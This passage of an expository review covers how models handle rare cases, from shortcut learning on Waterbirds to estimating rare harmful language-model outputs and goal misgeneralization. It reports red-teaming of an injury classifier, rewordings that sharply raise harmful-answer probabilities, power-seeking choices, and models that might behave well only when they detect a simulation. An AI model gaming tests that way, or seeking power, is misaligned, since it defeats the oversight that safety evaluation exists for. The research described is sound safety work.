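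In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 36 models and three related expressions, "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". They measured how strongly a model preferred "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" to the same sentence with "harder". General knowledge about rocks could produce this preference, so they checked whether it was stronger with "let alone" than with "or".

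Even very small models did well on tests of grammar. Nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on tests of meaning, as did all models trained on a human-scale amount of text. Some models of around 400 million parameters scored above 90% on both kinds of test. During the training of Pythia-12B, a larger model, accuracy on grammar peaked long before accuracy on meaning.

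Pythia-12B's grasp of the meaning of "let alone" tended to improve along with its knowledge of physical relations, with a correlation of 0.48. This does not prove that one caused the other, but "let alone" compares two points on a scale, and a model needs some knowledge of the scale to use it. By the end of training, the effect of "let alone" also appeared when the sentence put the rocks in the implausible order, so Pythia-12B was not just repeating what it knew about rocks.

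### What a useful relative has in common with the rare case

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related constructions might matter, whereas Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for them in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. For 15 grammatical phenomena, they estimated how much each of 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences strengthened a small transformer's preference for correct test sentences. They set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon itself and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. After retraining, accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The largest drops were generally in phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

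The influential sentences differed from random ones more in structure than in vocabulary. They met the phenomenon's structural conditions 4.7 times as often, but their vocabulary overlap with the test sentences was only 15% to 33% higher. One test required "themselves" after a plural subject containing a clause. One sentence that helped was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", whose subject is plural but contains no clause.

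Models can fail to learn a grammatical rule without direct examples of it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without direct examples of four phenomena. One was the use of words such as "anymore", which need a negative sentence. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not in standard English. The largest model got 86% of these pairs right with direct examples in its training text and 54% without them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on two of the other three phenomena also fell to chance or below. The drops in accuracy grew as the models trained on more text, so more ordinary text did not make up for the missing examples.

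Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose phenomena that seemed to depend on particular words or rare types of sentence, which probably explains much of the contrast with the other studies. Both unusual features of "a beautiful five days" appear in more common phrases. "A few days" also has "a" with a plural, and "a beautiful day" also has an adjective straight after "a". But the restriction on "anymore" applies to a small group of words, and a model has little else to learn it from once the sentences that use those words correctly are removed from the text.

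## Minority groups in image and text classification

In the grammar experiments, a model could learn part of what it needed for a rare phrase from common ones, but in classification, models often learn shortcuts from common examples that give the wrong answer on rare ones. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. A network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background.

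| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The general rule is to classify each image by the bird, which works in all four groups. A network that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right and all 240 exceptions wrong. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, a network's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

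Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The network must have relied partly on the birds, because a network that relied only on backgrounds would have scored zero on that group.

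The same gap appeared in two other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. In MultiNLI, a text dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are a shortcut because they often appear in contradictions. A language model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. In both cases, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 99.9%.

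### How memorization hides the failure

A photograph contains details that no other photograph shares, such as a particular pattern of leaves. A large network can use these details to label one image "waterbird" with almost no effect on its answers to other images. Once it has done this for all the exceptions, training accuracy is perfect and the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make the network rely on the bird instead of the background.

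In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in a simulation. Each example had a true feature and a misleading one, which was easier to learn and agreed with the label 90% of the time. With only these two features, the model learned the misleading one first, then learned the true one to classify the remaining 10% (the exceptions) correctly. It also did well on new exceptions. When Bayat and colleagues added random noise unique to each example, the model used the noise to memorize the exceptions and failed on new ones, a failure that the misleading feature alone had not caused.

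Training on a Waterbirds image had a larger estimated effect on a network's prediction for that image when the image was an exception, which suggests that the network had memorized more of the exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which networks often classified every minority example in the training set correctly, yet their worst-group accuracy on some test sets was almost 0%.

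### Larger networks and smaller weights

If memorization is the problem, a network with less room to memorize might do better on the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. *Overparameterization* means making a model larger than necessary to fit all its training data. The researchers weighted the loss so that every group counted equally, regardless of its size.

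The CelebA experiments varied the width of a ResNet10 network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong in testing, although their average accuracy was better. The Waterbirds experiments used simple classifiers trained on features from a fixed, pretrained network. A classifier with 90 random combinations of these features had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while classifiers large enough to fit all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Without equal weighting of the groups, models of every size did poorly on the worst group.

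Their explanation concerns the size of the weights. When many solutions fit the training data perfectly, the training of a linear classifier tends toward the one with the smallest weights, relative to how clearly it separates the classes. Suppose the background is a cleaner signal than the bird, which may be blurred or partly hidden. A classifier that uses the background has to memorize only the exceptions, whereas one that uses the bird has to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognize. With n training examples, of which n_min are exceptions, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the sum of squared weights is

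at most A + B·n_min for some classifier that uses only the background, and at least C·n for every classifier that uses only the bird,

where A, B and C do not depend on the number of examples. If exceptions are a small enough share of the data, the background is cheaper.

A small example with 1,000 training images shows the trade-off. The background misleads on 50 images and the bird's appearance misleads on 100, and both mislead on 5 of these. Each cue adds its weight to the right answer's score when it is correct and subtracts it when it misleads. Each image also has one detail that no other image has, which the classifier can weight separately. The right answer must score at least 1 on every image.

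- With a weight of 1 on the background, 950 images score 1. The other 50 score −1, so each needs a private weight of 2. The sum of squares is 1 + 50 × 2² = 201.
- With a weight of 1 on the bird, 100 images need a private weight of 2, and the sum is 1 + 100 × 2² = 401.

The best solution mixes the cues, with weights of about 0.67 on the background and 0.32 on the bird, giving a sum of about 143. When the cues conflict in a new image, the background outweighs the bird, so the classifier mislabels a clearly visible waterbird on land. With 150 exceptions instead of 50, using the background alone would give a sum of 601, and the best mixture puts the larger weight on the bird.

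A preference for small weights favored the general rule over memorization in the grokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, but here it favors a shortcut combined with memorization. The true feature is noisy, so relying on it would require more memorization than relying on the shortcut.

The same argument explains why counting the exceptions more heavily in the loss didn't fix the large models. The classifier has to fit every training image either way, so reweighting doesn't change which solution has the smallest weights, but discarding majority images does. If the example above keeps all 50 exceptions but only 50 ordinary images, and the bird suggests the wrong label for 10 of the 100, the weights come to 201 for the solution that uses the background and 41 for the one that uses the bird. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data, with equal numbers from each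 group. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, much lower than the 25.6% of the narrowest network trained on all the data.

Their full proof assumes that exceptions are much rarer than in Waterbirds, at most one example in 2,001 compared with one in 20. Later work also shows that larger models are not always worse on rare cases. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained image and language models without reweighting and found that larger ones did no worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. A theoretical study of regression, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), also found that greater size generally helps minority groups or leaves their results stable. Larger models did worse when reweighting had made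 small models good at the exceptions but large ones could memorize examples instead, which removed the benefit of reweighting.

### When memorization is the best strategy

Memorizing rare examples can also improve accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. If a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a training set of n examples will include many rare subpopulations only once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n and are worth learning, while others are so rare that they will hardly ever matter. A learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it came from, so it has to memorize all such examples to achieve the best expected accuracy.

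Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

the lowest achievable error + τ × (the expected number of once-seen training examples it gets wrong).

If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is an average over the possible frequencies, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has exactly one example in the training set.

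Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and getting one of them wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. Getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses would still get a tenth of them right, which reduces the loss to the roughly 7 points that Feldman reports. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, so memorization makes a considerable difference.

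The theory assumes that subpopulations have too little in common for a learner to predict one from the others, that all members of a subpopulation have the same label, and that learning one example helps with the rest. These assumptions fit an unusual species that looks like nothing else in its class, but not waterbirds on land, which differ from waterbirds on water only in their background. A single rule can cover both groups of waterbirds, and memorizing the 56 examples on land is a poor substitute for it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far Feldman's result applies to more typical datasets.

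### Pairs of similar images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for rare subpopulations in real data. They defined the memorization of a training example as

P(correct when trained with the example) − P(correct when trained without it).

To estimate this for every image in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. They measured each training image's influence on each test image in the same way.

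If the theory is right, many memorized training images should each help a network classify a particular test image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 different test images, and 774 of these depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. When Feldman and Zhang trained new networks without the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

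This is good evidence that memorization can help with rare inputs, but it explains only a small part of the memorization in these networks. By the same measure, the networks had memorized about 18,000 training images, of which at most 1,015 appear in the pairs. The others may have helped many test images slightly, or they may not have helped at all. The strongest effects came mostly from near-duplicates and photographs taken together, which are weak evidence about rare kinds of object. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, however, and those pairs were usually similar images taken separately. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the test to text, and the 2025 survey counts work on text as further support for the theory.

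Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorization will harm underrepresented groups most. How a network handles images of waterbirds on land depends on its training objective.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, weighting each group by its frequency. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues combined group DRO with two ways of limiting memorization: a much stronger penalty on large weights, and stopping after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

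| Training | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 100% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Without strong regularization, group DRO has little loss to reduce, because a network that has memorized every exception has a training loss near zero in all groups. It helped somewhat on Waterbirds but made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI. Under a strong regularization penalty, the network can't fit every example. Ordinary training then fits the exceptions poorly, as Feldman and Zhang's warning would suggest, while group DRO makes the network find a solution that works for them too.

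The drop from 60.0% to 21.3% under ordinary training also suggests that the first network learned something general about birds by fitting the exceptions, and did not just memorize the labels of 56 images.

With group DRO, the gap between training and test accuracy was still larger in small groups. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, and worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty rose to 90.5%. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training stopped at the same point. Oversampling the small groups worked almost as well as group DRO on Waterbirds but did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI.

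All of this requires someone to identify the groups in advance and label every training example.

### The right feature was already there

A network's last layer turns the features computed by earlier layers into a decision. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, leaving the other layers unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after this retraining. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic online comments, and the misleading feature is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

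| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Since the earlier layers did not change, they must already have contained most of the information needed to recognize the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this without any retraining by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray, which raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained with no exceptions scored 38.4% with ordinary backgrounds but 94% with gray ones.

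Pretraining on other photographs may have supplied the bird features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, which was a car or truck, a piece of clothing, or another digit. The label depended on the object, but the 0 or 1 matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. Networks trained with a perfect match misclassified every image in which the two halves conflicted. A new last layer could still recover the object accurately from these networks when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When 1% or 5% of training images were exceptions, a new last layer could recover all three kinds of object almost as well as a network trained on the objects alone. A few exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, even when its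 decisions relied too much on the 0 or 1.

Retraining the last layer worked better on new images than on the original training images, and a result from Feldman and Zhang suggests why. They found only 38 memorized images when they trained new last layers on top of a fixed network, compared with about 18,000 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that most memorization happens in the earlier layers, which already place a memorized image close to others of its class. A new last layer can therefore classify such images without relying much on the bird. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed network had already trained on all the images, including those left out when training the new layers.

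Some earlier studies had reported that retraining the last layer on new images helped even when those images contained as few exceptions as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that networks represent familiar and new images differently. Retraining did not help when the groups had the same proportions as in the original training. The methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, but giving both kinds of bird equal weight raises their share to 2.5%. So the network may already have the right feature, but the last layer needs more balanced examples to rely on it.

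### Finding the exceptions without labels

In practice, researchers may not know which examples are exceptions, and several recent methods use memorization to find them. Bayat and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, then had each one predict the labels of the other half. A network cannot have memorized images it has never seen, so its mistakes show where the shortcut fails. They then trained a new network with these predictions added to its scores. The loss starts low on ordinary images, where the shortcut already gives the right answer, and high on exceptions, so the new network learns mainly what the shortcut misses. Without using any group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA.

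*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why exceptions can stand out during training. In a simplified model, learning always slows down on majority examples, but it speeds up on an exception if the misleading feature is strong enough relative to the true one. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies memorized exceptions after training, which avoids having to choose when during training to look for them. Using these exceptions to rebalance the Waterbirds training data raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

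Text classification has been harder than image classification. Without group labels, Bayat and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 73.0% on MultiNLI but only from 67.2% to 68.1% on CivilComments. It reached 74.0% on CivilComments when they used group labels in a validation set to decide when to stop training.

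## Rare harmful outputs: training against them and estimating how often they occur

Waterbirds has only four groups, so researchers can measure a network's accuracy on each one. Nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a language model might do something harmful, and some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size.

### What a test without failures rules out

If a model fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance that n independent test queries produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if a test of n queries produces no failures, we can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Drug regulators apply this "rule of three" to side effects that no patient in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule also works for subgroups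 of patients.

If a model passes 10,000 test queries, the bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion real queries. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion queries would take three billion tests without a failure. Even a model with that failure rate would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion queries.

The bound is much weaker for a rare subcase. If only 10 of the 10,000 test queries belong to it, ten passes rule out only failure rates above 26%. The bound also holds only if the test queries resemble real ones and the testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. If testers catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

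### The injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made an early attempt to reach very low failure rates. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system to write story continuations in which no character is injured. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the original aim was a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury.

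A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A separate 304-million-parameter classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence described someone being injured. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. This strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but human raters liked the filtered continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

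Ziegler and colleagues trained their first classifier on 166,210 labeled passages, about 10% of which contained injuries. They then used *adversarial training*, searching for inputs that the classifier got wrong and training it on them. In the first of three rounds, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, which added about 1,500 training examples. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these descriptions, adding about 12,500 examples. In the third, contractors revised passages with software that suggested edits, adding about 4,900.

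The first and final classifiers each missed two injuries in a test of 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries. At that rate, each would miss about 20,000 injuries in a billion ordinary passages. Because this estimate rests on only two misses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2,400 to 72,000. The test was too small to show whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary stories, just as ordinary accuracy did not show the differences between flip-flop networks.

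Ziegler and colleagues therefore also measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure. With the software, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but contractors still found one in under an hour on average.

### A concept of injury or a list of cases

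Doubled search times do not show that the classifier learned what an injury is. If contractors try passages at random and training fixes half of the passages that fool the classifier, the average time to find one doubles, even if the classifier has learned nothing about the other half.

Other results show that the classifier did more than memorize the examples. Training on the handwritten and paraphrased passages made failures harder to find with the editing software. Classifiers from later rounds missed fewer of the passages that contractors had written to fool earlier classifiers.

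However, passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mostly gaps that three rounds of training had not closed. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier and found that the injuries the final classifier missed were somewhat less blatant than those the earlier ones missed. The worst of the final classifier's ten only implied that a character's father had died, whereas the first classifier had missed a passage about a lost hand. But when the researchers searched for failures themselves, using different strategies from the contractors, they found passages with direct injuries.

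This evidence suggests that training taught the classifier to recognize injuries beyond the examples found, but not everything a person would recognize as an injury. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better than this small classifier. They also expected the basic problem to remain, because the best models of 2022 still failed to understand many things that people understand.

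### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behavior the query's *elicitation probability*. This probability is informative even when a test produces no failures, because a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful answer is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

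Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n queries. Their method relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the scores have a tail of one of these shapes, the Gumbel. It follows that

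−log Q(n) = C / nᶜ,

where C and c are positive constants. On suitable axes this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend.

Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in queries should multiply the exponent by two-thirds. The forecast for the highest probability is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

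Jones and colleagues' main test covered four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

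These experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes much less compute than sampling answers and judging them. A smaller experiment gave more direct evidence by sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that experiment, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast power-seeking and similar choices by Claude 3.5 Sonnet under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instructions in the test had made the model favor the bad option. The choices were answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

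The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model can violate. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie in the extreme tail. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase.

### When the tail has a different cause

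The bell curve's poor results show that typical queries are a bad guide to the riskiest ones. The method of Jones and colleagues avoids this problem by using only the riskiest queries in the test, but it still assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the near tail. That assumption is plausible if a model applies one general rule that gradually becomes less reliable as queries get harder. It is much less plausible if the model has separate patches, because a query that none of them covers can fail for a reason that doesn't show up in any test query.

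Suppose that one query in 100,000 belongs to a subcase that no patch covers, and that the model fails on such queries half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The line through the ten highest scores might then give the same 1.7% forecast as in the example above. But a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one query on which the model fails with 50% probability. The base-24 Collatz model had a gap of this kind for inputs with a long first loop.

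Fixing known failures can create a gap between the near tail and the far tail. Jones and colleagues hope that developers will use forecasts to patch rare failures before deployment. If the model learns the general concept from this training, the risk should fall across the whole tail. If it learns only to handle queries like the ones tested, the risk will fall only in the near tail, and a new forecast will be too optimistic.

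*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that safety training leaves gaps between similar queries. The researchers took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewordings generally kept the meaning but often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. A model that refused based on a request's meaning should not be this sensitive to its wording.

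Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful outputs. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but across 10,000 sampled answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that such mistakes were rarer than that.

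Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model produces a certain answer a thousand times as often as the original, that answer counts for only a thousandth. The estimate of the original model's failure probability is the average, over k sampled answers x, of

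h(x) × P(x under the original model) / P(x under the altered model),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The result therefore supports forecasts about new wordings of known requests, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

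### Outputs too rare to sample

Some failures depend on rare inputs rather than on chance in the model's answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They fed random sequences of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight kinds of text, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

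Two of the four methods use importance sampling on the inputs. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then correct the estimate for having favored those inputs. One method adjusts each position in the input separately, and the other also accounts for how tokens interact.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations without finding an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each final activation into a part that favors the target and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every remainder, so n real activations yield n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

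Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The search method that considers interactions did better than the other on larger models. But before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

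Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with a population of artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If half the population passes each step, 30 steps correspond to a probability of about one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally.

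Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. The measure that Wu and Hilton used gives an estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4. By this measure, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be better when the failure would be catastrophic, although too many false alarms would waste effort.

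The new method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and some of its worst underestimates occurred when the real tail did not fit that shape. It can also produce activations that no actual text would cause. Parulekar and Liu therefore say that their estimates do not certify a model as safe. Like Wu and Hilton, they studied single tokens in very small models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event sampling to whole passages, but according to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measure the readability of simple stories, not harm.

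### Reducing a risk without finding an example

Developers can also use these estimates in training, by adjusting a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. When the estimate comes from failures found by a search method, this amounts to adversarial training. Wu and Hilton point out that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against another, so they remain interested in extrapolation, which might lower the probability of a failure that no search can find.

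Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the probability of rare outputs without running any inputs through the network. They calculate from the weights how each layer transforms the whole distribution of inputs, tracking averages, correlations and more complex statistics. For networks with four hidden layers, their estimates had a typical error below 30% at probabilities of around one in 570,000. The same amount of computation would have allowed only 5,695 samples, which would almost never include such an output.

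In principle, a developer could use this approach to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in its training data. So far the approach works well only on networks with random weights. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think estimates for trained networks will have to separate the structure that training created from weights that still behave as if random. A patch for a rare subcase would be part of that structure, and an estimate that treated its weights as random could miss both the patch and the inputs on which the patch fails.

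## Aligned behavior in situations that training rarely covers

An AI system can also fail in a rare situation because it learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. A simple example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training.

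When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the first agent probably ran into most of those coins by accident.

Running to the end had earned the full reward in every training level, so nothing in training favored the coin. But when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits 55.5% of the misplaced coins, it would have lost less than 1% of its reward in this training. The Waterbirds networks, by contrast, kept relying on backgrounds even though 5% of their training images were exceptions. One possible reason is that a coin looks the same in every level,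 whereas birds can be hard to recognize.

The test levels resembled those 2% of training levels, so the improvement could have been a patch. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) provides better evidence of a general rule. In its experiment, the coin could lie anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The agent learned to go for coins anywhere in a level, including the first four-fifths, where it had never seen one.

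Other tasks needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. As they enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the agents improved, but they kept relying on its usual location until the area was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

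### Why dangerous situations are rare in training

In a *high-stakes situation*, a single wrong action can do serious or irreversible harm. Most of an AI agent's work involves no such situations. Finishing the task and behaving well usually require the same actions, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did. They conflict only in unusual cases, such as when an agent can finish its work only by breaking into someone else's computer.

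Developers cannot safely oversample real cases, because an agent's mistakes in them do real harm. They can simulate such cases, but a simulation may contain signs that it isn't real, such as emails that read as if a language model wrote them. A model could then learn to behave well only when it notices these signs, or learn that its actions in a simulation do not matter.

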